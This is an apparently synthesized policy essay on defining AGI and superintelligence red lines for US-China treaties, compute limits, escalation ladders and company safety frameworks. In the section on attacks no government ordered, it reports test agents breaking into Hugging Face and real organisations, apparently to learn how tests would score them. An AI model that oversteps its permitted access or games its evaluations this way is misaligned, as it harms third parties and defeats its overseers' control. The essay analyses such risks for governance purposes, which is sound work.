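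Other definitions concern mental ability. Scher and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and many co-authors tried to make this measurable, with a well-educated adult as the standard. They used a psychological theory to choose ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, hearing and several kinds of memory. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories.

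This score would give inspectors something to check, but it gives every ability the same weight, however dangerous. A model with full marks in everything except hearing could score 90 and fall short of AGI, though the lack of hearing would hardly prevent it from designing a cyberweapon. Negotiators could set the limit at 80 or 60 instead, but they would then be choosing a point on a scale, which using AGI as the threshold was supposed to avoid.

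Aguirre would draw the line at systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that is brilliant at predicting the shapes of proteins but can do nothing else. The combination is closer to what people fear, but all three properties are matters of degree.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, and the answer would also depend on the world's defences. A model that met it today might not meet it after governments had secured their biological laboratories, even if the model itself was unchanged.

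These differences matter for systems that already exist. The table applies four of the definitions to Claude as Anthropic used it in August 2026, when it led 26 per cent of the company's AI research under human supervision.

| Definition | Does it cover Claude? |
|---|---|
| AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most valuable work | Probably not, since people still supervised the research it led |
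| AGI as full marks in ten mental abilities | Not if it falls short in even one |
| AGI as high intelligence, generality and autonomy together | Arguably, depending on how much autonomy counts as high |
| Superintelligence as the ability to destroy humanity | Presumably not, but nobody could safely check |

Negotiators could argue about the third row for a long time. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to stop Claude would point out how few of its agents' decisions people checked, and an American who wanted to protect it would reply that people still directed the agents. They could swap arguments once a Chinese company had a similar system.

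### How treaty drafters get round the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have proposed a treaty on superintelligence. In its first article, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce, the parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, and not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The second promise is included because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use almost the same words in their own draft treaty. Both treaties are justified by the danger of superintelligence, but their prohibitions begin much earlier.

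The second promise is there because someone might build a superintelligence by accident. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That rule depends on what the designers intended, but an AI company might intend to build a better programming assistant and produce something far more dangerous.

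But "materially advance" is even vaguer than "superintelligence". A better algorithm, a faster chip or a good textbook might qualify. Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring the parties to presume that any project that breaks the treaty's limits on training without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. A government could not defend the project by showing that the model was harmless or that its developer had only commercial aims. Inspectors would have to establish how much computation the project had used, but not whether the model was superintelligent.

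Most of the limits are therefore quantities that inspectors can measure. Besides the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the draft forbids more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Runs above 10²² could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues also specify how to count operations. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer might try to make a run look smaller by changing the format. The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

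The limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities supports the limits on training by making it slow to train a forbidden model in secret. At their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, or about four years at half speed. But the same chips could reach 10²³ in about 73 days at maximum speed. In principle, a group with a copy of an existing model could exceed the limit on further training within a few months, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

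The draft also has some vague terms. Scher and colleagues admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they regulate total computing capacity instead. They acknowledge that their definition of AI, adapted from an American whistleblower bill, may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They don't want to restrict the ban to machine learning, because developers might then seek another route to superintelligence. These ambiguities are easier to tolerate than a dispute over whether a system is superintelligent, since a mistake might only mean that inspectors waste some time visiting a weather-forecasting centre.

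The numbers would also need updating as algorithms improve. The draft gives control to a council whose first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. If they disagreed about adding a new technique to the approved list, developers would have to do without it in large runs. But if the technical body wanted to lower the 10²⁴ limit, either government could refuse, and the limit would stay the same while the models it allowed became more capable. Naming superintelligence in the treaty would then help, because the other government could argue that the limit no longer served the purpose they had both accepted.

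Ending a ban raises similar problems. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a scientific consensus on safety, but someone would have to judge when scientists had reached one. Finke argues that the conditions that best capture whether AI has become safe are usually the hardest to verify. An expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. As a compromise, he recommends a fixed-term ban, during which a new organisation would work out what should follow and governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The eight arms-control and environmental cases he examined offer little guidance, because none of the treaties specifies conditions for ending it entirely.

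### Vague standards without a judge

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support deterrence, also object to AGI as a line, calling it a "vacuous" threshold. If five engineers disagree about whether their own model is AGI, their government can't tell whether it is about to be attacked. Hendrycks published his ten-part definition of AGI only a month later, so he evidently thought the term could be defined more precisely.

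Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague lines partly by pointing to legal standards such as "reasonable". They call tax law, which in their view largely avoids such terms, particularly fragile. This is an exaggeration, since American companies can deduct only a "reasonable" allowance for salaries. But people do arrange their affairs to fall just inside exact rules. A developer facing a cap of 10²⁴ operations might plan a run of 9.9 × 10²³ and look for a way to get more out of it. Similarly, Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a treaty, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. A vague standard is harder to exploit because the developer doesn't know exactly where the limit is.

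The comparison with domestic law is weaker when there is no court. A judge settles one dispute with a ruling that helps other people predict how the next will be decided. Under MAIM, a government would decide for itself whether its rival had crossed the line and then carry out the punishment. It would have a strong incentive to see danger in the rival's programme and to describe its own as harmless.

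Rivals have nevertheless lived with vague terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against "strategic" missiles without specifying exactly how these differed from shorter-range ones. In 1997, the United States and Russia tried to settle the matter with numbers, agreeing that defences against shorter-range missiles could be tested only against targets with a range of up to 3,500 kilometres and a speed of up to five kilometres a second. The United States left the treaty in 2002, before that agreement came into force.

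A dispute over a radar's purpose was shorter but caused more trouble. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, but it did not restrict radars for tracking objects in space. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government insisted that it was for space tracking, and did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty. The United States had time to keep arguing because an unfinished radar was not an immediate threat. A government that thought its rival was months away from superintelligence could not reasonably wait six years for an admission.

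Vague terms can work without a court if both sides have time to argue about them and can tolerate being wrong for a while. AGI is a poor candidate on both counts. A council of experts could settle disputes over the term, similar to the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on. Finke thinks governments might resist having to obey such a council, because its members might weigh the risks differently than they do. He also assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That makes definitions more important, because a state accused of a breach loses less reputation if it can plausibly say it has not built AGI.

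### What the two governments call it

By late 2026, the American government was using the word "superintelligence" in a different sense, to mean AI in general. President Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred "super intelligence", or SI. This usage covers existing systems, from spam filters to Claude.

The new name led to mismatched statements in September, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". China's State Council used almost identical wording, but announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that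 both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use the new term.

The mismatch did no harm, because both governments meant AI in general and neither had promised to limit it. It would matter in a treaty that banned superintelligence, because the American text, read in the administration's sense, would outlaw every AI product in the country. The drafters would have to define the word in a way that contradicted official usage or choose a different word.

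Public debate has the same problem. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, uses "SI" to mean AI of any kind. It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wanted to "ban artificial superintelligence". A reader who applied the first meaning throughout would think she wanted to ban all AI. "Superintelligence" was useful as a line mainly because people already knew roughly what it meant, and the administration's usage weakens that advantage. Schelling similarly worried that digging harbours with nuclear explosives would weaken the line against using nuclear weapons.

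The two governments moved closer to discussing limits that autumn. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. By 10 November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

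Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. VOA quotes Trump telling the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

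The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump had told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which draws on a Reuters report.

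## Drawing lines at acts instead of capability levels

Governments may be able to agree on a limit without defining AGI if the limit applies to acts, because many acts either happen or don't, while capability comes in degrees. Two governments could argue for months about whether a model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous, but they would have little trouble agreeing that it had shut down a power station. A rule against shutting down power stations would not require them to measure the model's capability.

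### The treaty that asked who had exploded a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty draws its line at an act. It gives different duties to states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer such weapons to anyone (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty therefore needed to define these states, at a time when countries had many degrees of nuclear ability. Canada, for example, had reactors and skilled physicists but no bomb. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whatever its other nuclear abilities. Five countries met this test, and nobody disputed which they were.

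The date mattered as much as the act because it had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no government could gain the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state by rushing to test a bomb. India exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan did so in 1998, but neither counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Whether a state has exploded a nuclear device is a good way to classify it, but an explosion is a poor warning that another state is about to get the bomb. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without exploding any, and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Their design was so simple that the United States had dropped a bomb of the same type on Hiroshima without testing it first. The treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not they explode one, and inspectors look for violations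 mainly by accounting for uranium and plutonium. For AI, this is closer to counting chips than to waiting for a system to commit a forbidden act.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks, and deceive its developers or regulators about any of these. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and to deny countries with weaker rules access to global markets. The list had no legal force and has mainly influenced later campaigns.

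The largest of these is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hendrycks. The call does not commit them to any particular line, though its website gives examples and credits the one on self-replication to Chinese and American scientists. Leaving the lines open probably made the call easier to sign, but two signatories could have quite different rules in mind. The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and report that the same six dangers came up at each, though it is easier to agree on a list of dangers than on what exactly to forbid.

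The campaign seemed almost certain to miss its deadline. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for stronger oversight of frontier AI, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the 22 asked UN members to explore a new institution to bring governments together when AI crossed "defined capability thresholds". They had gone back to drawing lines at capability levels, and they did not say what the thresholds should be. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks. Even if countries kept to his timetable, they could finish almost a year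 after the campaign's deadline.

The United States and China had more success with a much narrower line. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States had committed to total human control of its nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that he invited China and Russia to make similar statements. When President Biden met Xi in Lima that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). China's official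 summary also affirmed the need for human control, but BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether any further talks or action would follow.

The statement has the all-or-nothing form that Schelling favoured. Both governments also gave up little by making it, because neither was known to want a machine to make any launch decisions.

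Later versions were broader and less specific. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) connects the Lima statement to China's account of the September 2026 summit, which said that "AI must be kept under human control". That wording could apply to a chatbot as well as a missile. The unwritten understanding from Shenzhen, as Bessent described it in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), rules out autonomous AI only in "major military actions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

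Their conduct earlier in the year gives some reason to doubt that they will. In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a pledge affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The pledge was not binding, but Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that neither the United States nor China would sign it. They had been willing to rule out delegating one decision that neither wanted to delegate, but they would not accept 20 principles that might affect weapons they were building.

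### When a forbidden act is really an ability

Many of the proposed lines forbid abilities, although they sound like bans on acts. Three of the five Beijing lines forbid AI systems that are "able to" do certain things, including copying themselves and carrying out serious cyberattacks. A fourth forbids systems that "substantially" increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which is also a matter of degree. Only the line on power-seeking forbids an action, and even that applies only if the system increases its power "unduly".

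The Global Call's website separates AI uses from AI behaviours, but it describes behaviours as what systems "can do". The bans it gives as examples for behaviours cover developing systems "capable of" replicating themselves without authorisation and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control, among others. Its examples for uses are mostly acts, such as giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some examples combine an act with a capability. Releasing a hacking agent is an act, but the proposed ban covers only agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, so somebody would have to test whether an agent can do that.

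Self-copying illustrates the difference. An AI system either has or hasn't put a working copy of itself on an outside computer, but whether it is *able* to do so depends on how often it has to succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 100. It would score 1 per cent on a test, and its developer could reasonably call it incompetent. But if the company's agents made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent. A regulator who wanted to ban the ability would still have to pick a point on a scale, by choosing an acceptable success rate and perhaps a number of attempts.

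The campaigners have a good reason to accept this difficulty. A government can punish someone after a fraud, but it may be unable to recall an AI system that has already spread across the internet. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. On this view, a line at the act itself would be useless, even though it would be clear. The article compares limits on behaviour to the safeguards that stop nuclear plants from melting down.

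### Four acts that rivals might forbid

To work as a firebreak, an act should be discrete and visible to a rival. It should also be necessary for the harm, since otherwise a government could cause the same harm another way. Finally, the state that promises not to do it has to be able to keep the promise. The table applies these tests to four candidates.

| Act | Discrete? | Visible to a rival? | Necessary for the harm? | Under the state's control? |
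|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Mostly, but an officer might merely approve its advice | No | No, since bad advice from AI could also lead people to launch | Yes |
| Using AI to attack a nuclear command network | Yes, once it does damage | The damage may be, but not who ordered it | No, since people could carry out the attack themselves | Not entirely |
| An AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission | Yes | Seldom | No, since it could do damage from its developer's own computers | Only through safeguards |
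| Publishing a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks | The publication is, but the ability isn't | Yes | No, since its developer or a thief could misuse it | Largely, through the law |

The ban on nuclear delegation depends heavily on each government's interest in keeping it. A rival can't tell from a satellite photograph what software is running in a command bunker. But a leader who gave launch authority to an unreliable system would risk his own country first, so he has a reason to leave that authority with humans even if nobody checks. That reason is weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union prepared for this situation by building Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if a nuclear strike had destroyed the high command. According to most accounts, officers in a protected bunker still had to take the last step.

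Human control can also mean very little, since an officer with five minutes to act might approve whatever the computer recommended. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his proposal and cites Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

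A decision made entirely by humans may still rest on an AI system's mistake. War on the Rocks warns that AI used in early warning could produce false intelligence, and that its advice could favour escalation. It says a false AI-generated report nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A president who believed such a report and ordered a launch would not have crossed the Lima line.

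Publishing a model is the easiest of the four acts for a rival to see, but the rival would still have to show that the model was dangerous enough to fall under the ban. It could not test a model that a company kept to itself. It could download and test a published one, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the copies.

### Attacks that no government ordered

An AI system can commit a forbidden act without anyone deciding that it should, as happened in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, the earliest of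 them in April.

The attack on Hugging Face came close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, depending on what counts as serious financial loss or equivalent harm. No body had the authority to decide whether it had. The 22 leaders who called for more oversight in September pointed out that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

These incidents are a problem for deterrence because a threat works by influencing someone's decision. If neither the American government nor OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, a threat of retaliation could not have dissuaded them, only made them more careful when they designed the test. That effect is useful but much weaker than the one strategists expect from a red line, where a leader sees the line and orders his forces to stop.

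The victim may also be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had its own agents' records, but it did not establish until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that those agents were probably responsible. American and Chinese experts have warned, according to The Straits Times, that if an AI system interfered with a country's nuclear command network, that country's government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. An officer in Beijing with a few minutes and no access to an American company's records would have little chance of working out what had happened.

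Nuclear rivals have survived accidents of this kind. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident and would take every precaution against another. Khrushchev had some reason to believe him, because an American president can ground reconnaissance flights. It would be harder to give the same assurance about thousands of agents in a private company's data centre, particularly if the company didn't yet know what they had done.

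Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, proposes that only humans should be allowed to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If a state's AI system attacked such a target without orders, the state would have broken the rule by failing to control it. This gives governments a reason to supervise their companies and prevents them from fully excusing an attack by blaming the AI system. The victim would still have to decide how severely to respond to an attack that might have been an accident. Excusing accidents would let a government order an attack and call it a failed test, perhaps several times, as long as each attack was too small to justify a war. But if the victim treated every accident as deliberate, the two countries might fight over a mistake.

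A better place to draw the line may be at what a government does after an incident. It can tell its rival promptly, shut down the agents and hand over enough records to support its account. Each is a discrete act that the government can choose whether to take. The victim could also treat a refusal as evidence about whether the attack was an accident. Jiang has called for a military hotline for AI incidents, and the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose. For this to work, companies would have to detect what their agents had done and report it quickly, which took OpenAI a week in July.

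### Proof before deployment

One objection to act-based lines is that they come too late. A ban on releasing an engineered virus does not help people who have already caught it. The Global Call's supporters reply that they want developers to prove, before releasing a system, that it won't cross a line, and to redesign it if they can't. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of current language models probably could not do this. It is very hard to trace why such a model produces a particular answer, and people keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. A government that enforced the rule strictly might therefore have to keep most current models off the market.

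The reply also loses some of the simplicity of drawing a line at an act. A developer who has to prove that a model will never copy itself must show what the model would do in situations that haven't happened yet, and a foreign rival would have to believe the proof. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could check systems from any company or country.

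Many of the lines also have wide grey areas. An AI agent that acquires more computing power to finish a task may be seeking power, or it may just be doing what its user asked. The campaigners would start with one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly isn't, then work through the cases in between until little doubt remains. They expect this to be easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for power-seeking. Specialists have already begun this work for chemical weapons. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported on ways people might misuse AI, and the campaigners think its list could form the basis of a red line.

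## Graduated restraint in place of a single line

A government can prepare a series of measures instead of relying on a single line, and use stronger ones as a rival goes further, so that its response to a small step is also small. This might suit AI if capability rises gradually. The best-known scheme of this kind is the escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in *On Escalation* in 1965.

### Kahn's forty-four rungs

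Kahn's earlier writing treated escalation as likely to get out of control. An article in Prospect magazine suggests that the Cuban missile crisis changed his view by showing that two governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. His ladder starts with a crisis that neither side quite believes in and ends with an uncontrolled "spasm" of nuclear attacks. The table follows the list in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age*.

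| Group | Rungs | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | None |

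The "central sanctuary" is the superpowers' own territory, and an "exemplary" attack is one meant mainly to make a point. Kahn regarded all six thresholds as firebreaks, places where the character of a conflict changes sharply. In extracts collected in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he also compares the scheme to a seven-floor department store, where leaders can choose among many options on one floor without going up to the next.

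Kahn's ladder contains firebreaks rather than replacing them. He wrote that many "relatively continuous" paths led from a minor crisis to all-out war, but he did not think every step mattered equally. In a collection of his remarks published by the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded, he says that no other line in a war is "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion" as the one against using nuclear weapons. He thought two or three uses would weaken that line badly, and that escalation was more likely to run out of control after the second or third use than after the first. Because governments can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it, he advised them to preserve whatever thresholds they had.

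Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, well below the threshold of no nuclear use. He meant a weapon that someone fires by accident or without authority, or that a government fires deliberately while pretending it was an accident. He presumed that the other side would accept it as an isolated episode. His nuclear firebreak was therefore a line against unmistakably deliberate use, which leaves more room for argument than a line against any nuclear explosion.

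### Responses and restraints

The ladder in MAIM consists of actions a state might take against a rival's AI project, rising from espionage through secret sabotage, open sabotage and physical attack to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues mark thresholds between these stages, as Kahn did. These thresholds are easier to recognise than any in AI capability, since it is clear, for example, whether a missile has hit a data centre. A graduated scheme could therefore have firebreaks among the responses even if AI progress has none.

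Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the order of responses on their escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. But the ladder doesn't match each response to a stage of AI development. They list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems of AI, meaning open-ended problems that need continual adjustment and have no purely technical solution.

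A ladder of restraints is a series of things a developer must do before it goes further, such as passing a safety test or securing its model against theft. The developer moves up this ladder by choice, ideally before anyone is in danger, while a state moves up a ladder of responses because of something it thinks its rival has done. A developer that misjudges its rung may waste a few months or leave a model poorly protected. If a state makes the same mistake, it may attack a company that was training a harmless commercial model.

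The two ladders could support each other. Two governments might agree on the safeguards a developer needs at each level, and respond only if a developer proceeded without them. A rival would then need to check whether the safeguards were in place as well as how capable the model was. Some safeguards would be easier to check than others. For example, inspectors can more easily confirm that a company has locked up its chips than that its software reliably catches misbehaving agents.

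### Leaving the line unannounced

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They define it as shaping the rival's perception of risk, and they want states to use all three of the following methods: precise lines announced in advance, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. If talking failed, a limited early response could still show that the rival had gone too far.

Suppose a rival knows that a government will respond at 100 on some scale of AI capability. It can advance to 99 without triggering a response. Now suppose it knows only that the response will come somewhere between 60 and 100, with every point equally likely. The step from 60 to 61 then carries a 1 in 40 risk of triggering the response. If the rival reaches 80 without a response, the risk of the next step is 1 in 20, and at 90 it is 1 in 10. Even a small step in this range carries some risk, so salami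 tactics become much less attractive. Kahn similarly thought that the main deterrent to escalation is fear that the other side will react, or overreact.

This works only if the government making the threat has a point at which it will act. A government that has only put off the decision may keep putting it off, and a rival that has reached 90 without a response may conclude that there is no line. Ambiguity also weakens the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed. A developer at 65 that doesn't intend to go further can't be sure that it is safe, so it has little reason not to speed up or hide its work.

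Early responses have a different problem, because they are meant to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. That may be true of the general threat. But a developer whose training run fails might blame its own engineers, especially as such runs are unpredictable even without interference. If it doesn't know that a rival was responsible, it can't learn that it has crossed that rival's line. The lower rungs are the least likely to start a war partly because they are secret, but that secrecy also makes them poor signals.

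Hendrycks and Khoja also address the worry that a determined state would race on regardless. They argue that the responses would still make it spend money on protection instead of research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions before others considered anything drastic. But protection is ambiguous evidence of intentions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the training of its next model, partly to protect the model's weights better. An American regulator would see this as a safety measure, but a Chinese intelligence agency might see a company making itself harder to spy on, though the step is much milder than moving a data centre underground.

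### Tiers that companies set for themselves

AI developers already use graduated restraints. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the early ones as "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if necessary. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. Karnofsky wanted to pair each ability with the hardest test that anyone could practically run. One example was whether a model could guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Companies were using much easier tests. A model that failed them was clearly not dangerous in that way, but passing was only weak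 evidence that it was, as Anthropic later found.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that in April 2025 the company cut the framework's risk levels from four to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while the model is still in development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management has the final say, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

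Anthropic's 2023 policy used numbered AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide that protection in time. By 2024, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. The February 2026 rewrite relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops the promise to pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

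A company can rewrite its own tiers, which is the obvious weakness of graduated restraint. OpenAI removed a category in 2025. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the company's reasons unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still watch for it.

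On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. The same announcement promised stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, so a revision need not weaken the framework. But a foreign rival would have to read each new version to learn whether the old promise still held.

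One reasonable defence of rewriting the frameworks is that the first ones were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. Karnofsky thought that if companies had waited to find the right thresholds, the research might have taken years, and AI could have become dangerous in the meantime. He preferred rough commitments that companies would improve as they learned more. This defence is strongest when a company corrects a threshold that no model is near, and weaker when a model has just reached the threshold and the company has a financial stake in the result.

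Both companies' commitments also depend on what competitors do. AiNews noted that OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles a self-enforcing limit, since OpenAI would keep its safeguards as long as others kept theirs. Anthropic's exception is looser, because a competitor closing the gap would free Anthropic from its old promise even if that competitor took every precaution.

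### Putting the tiers into law

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed taking some of these decisions away from companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and tests, and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. The authorities could also stop a company from training or using a model if its abilities had passed set thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic had broken one of its own nine months earlier, which lends some support to his argument for a law.

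One of his rungs would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. However fast its AI researchers worked, a company could get through at most four generations of self-improving models a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. The rule would limit the number of steps without limiting their size, but it would give people time to examine each one.

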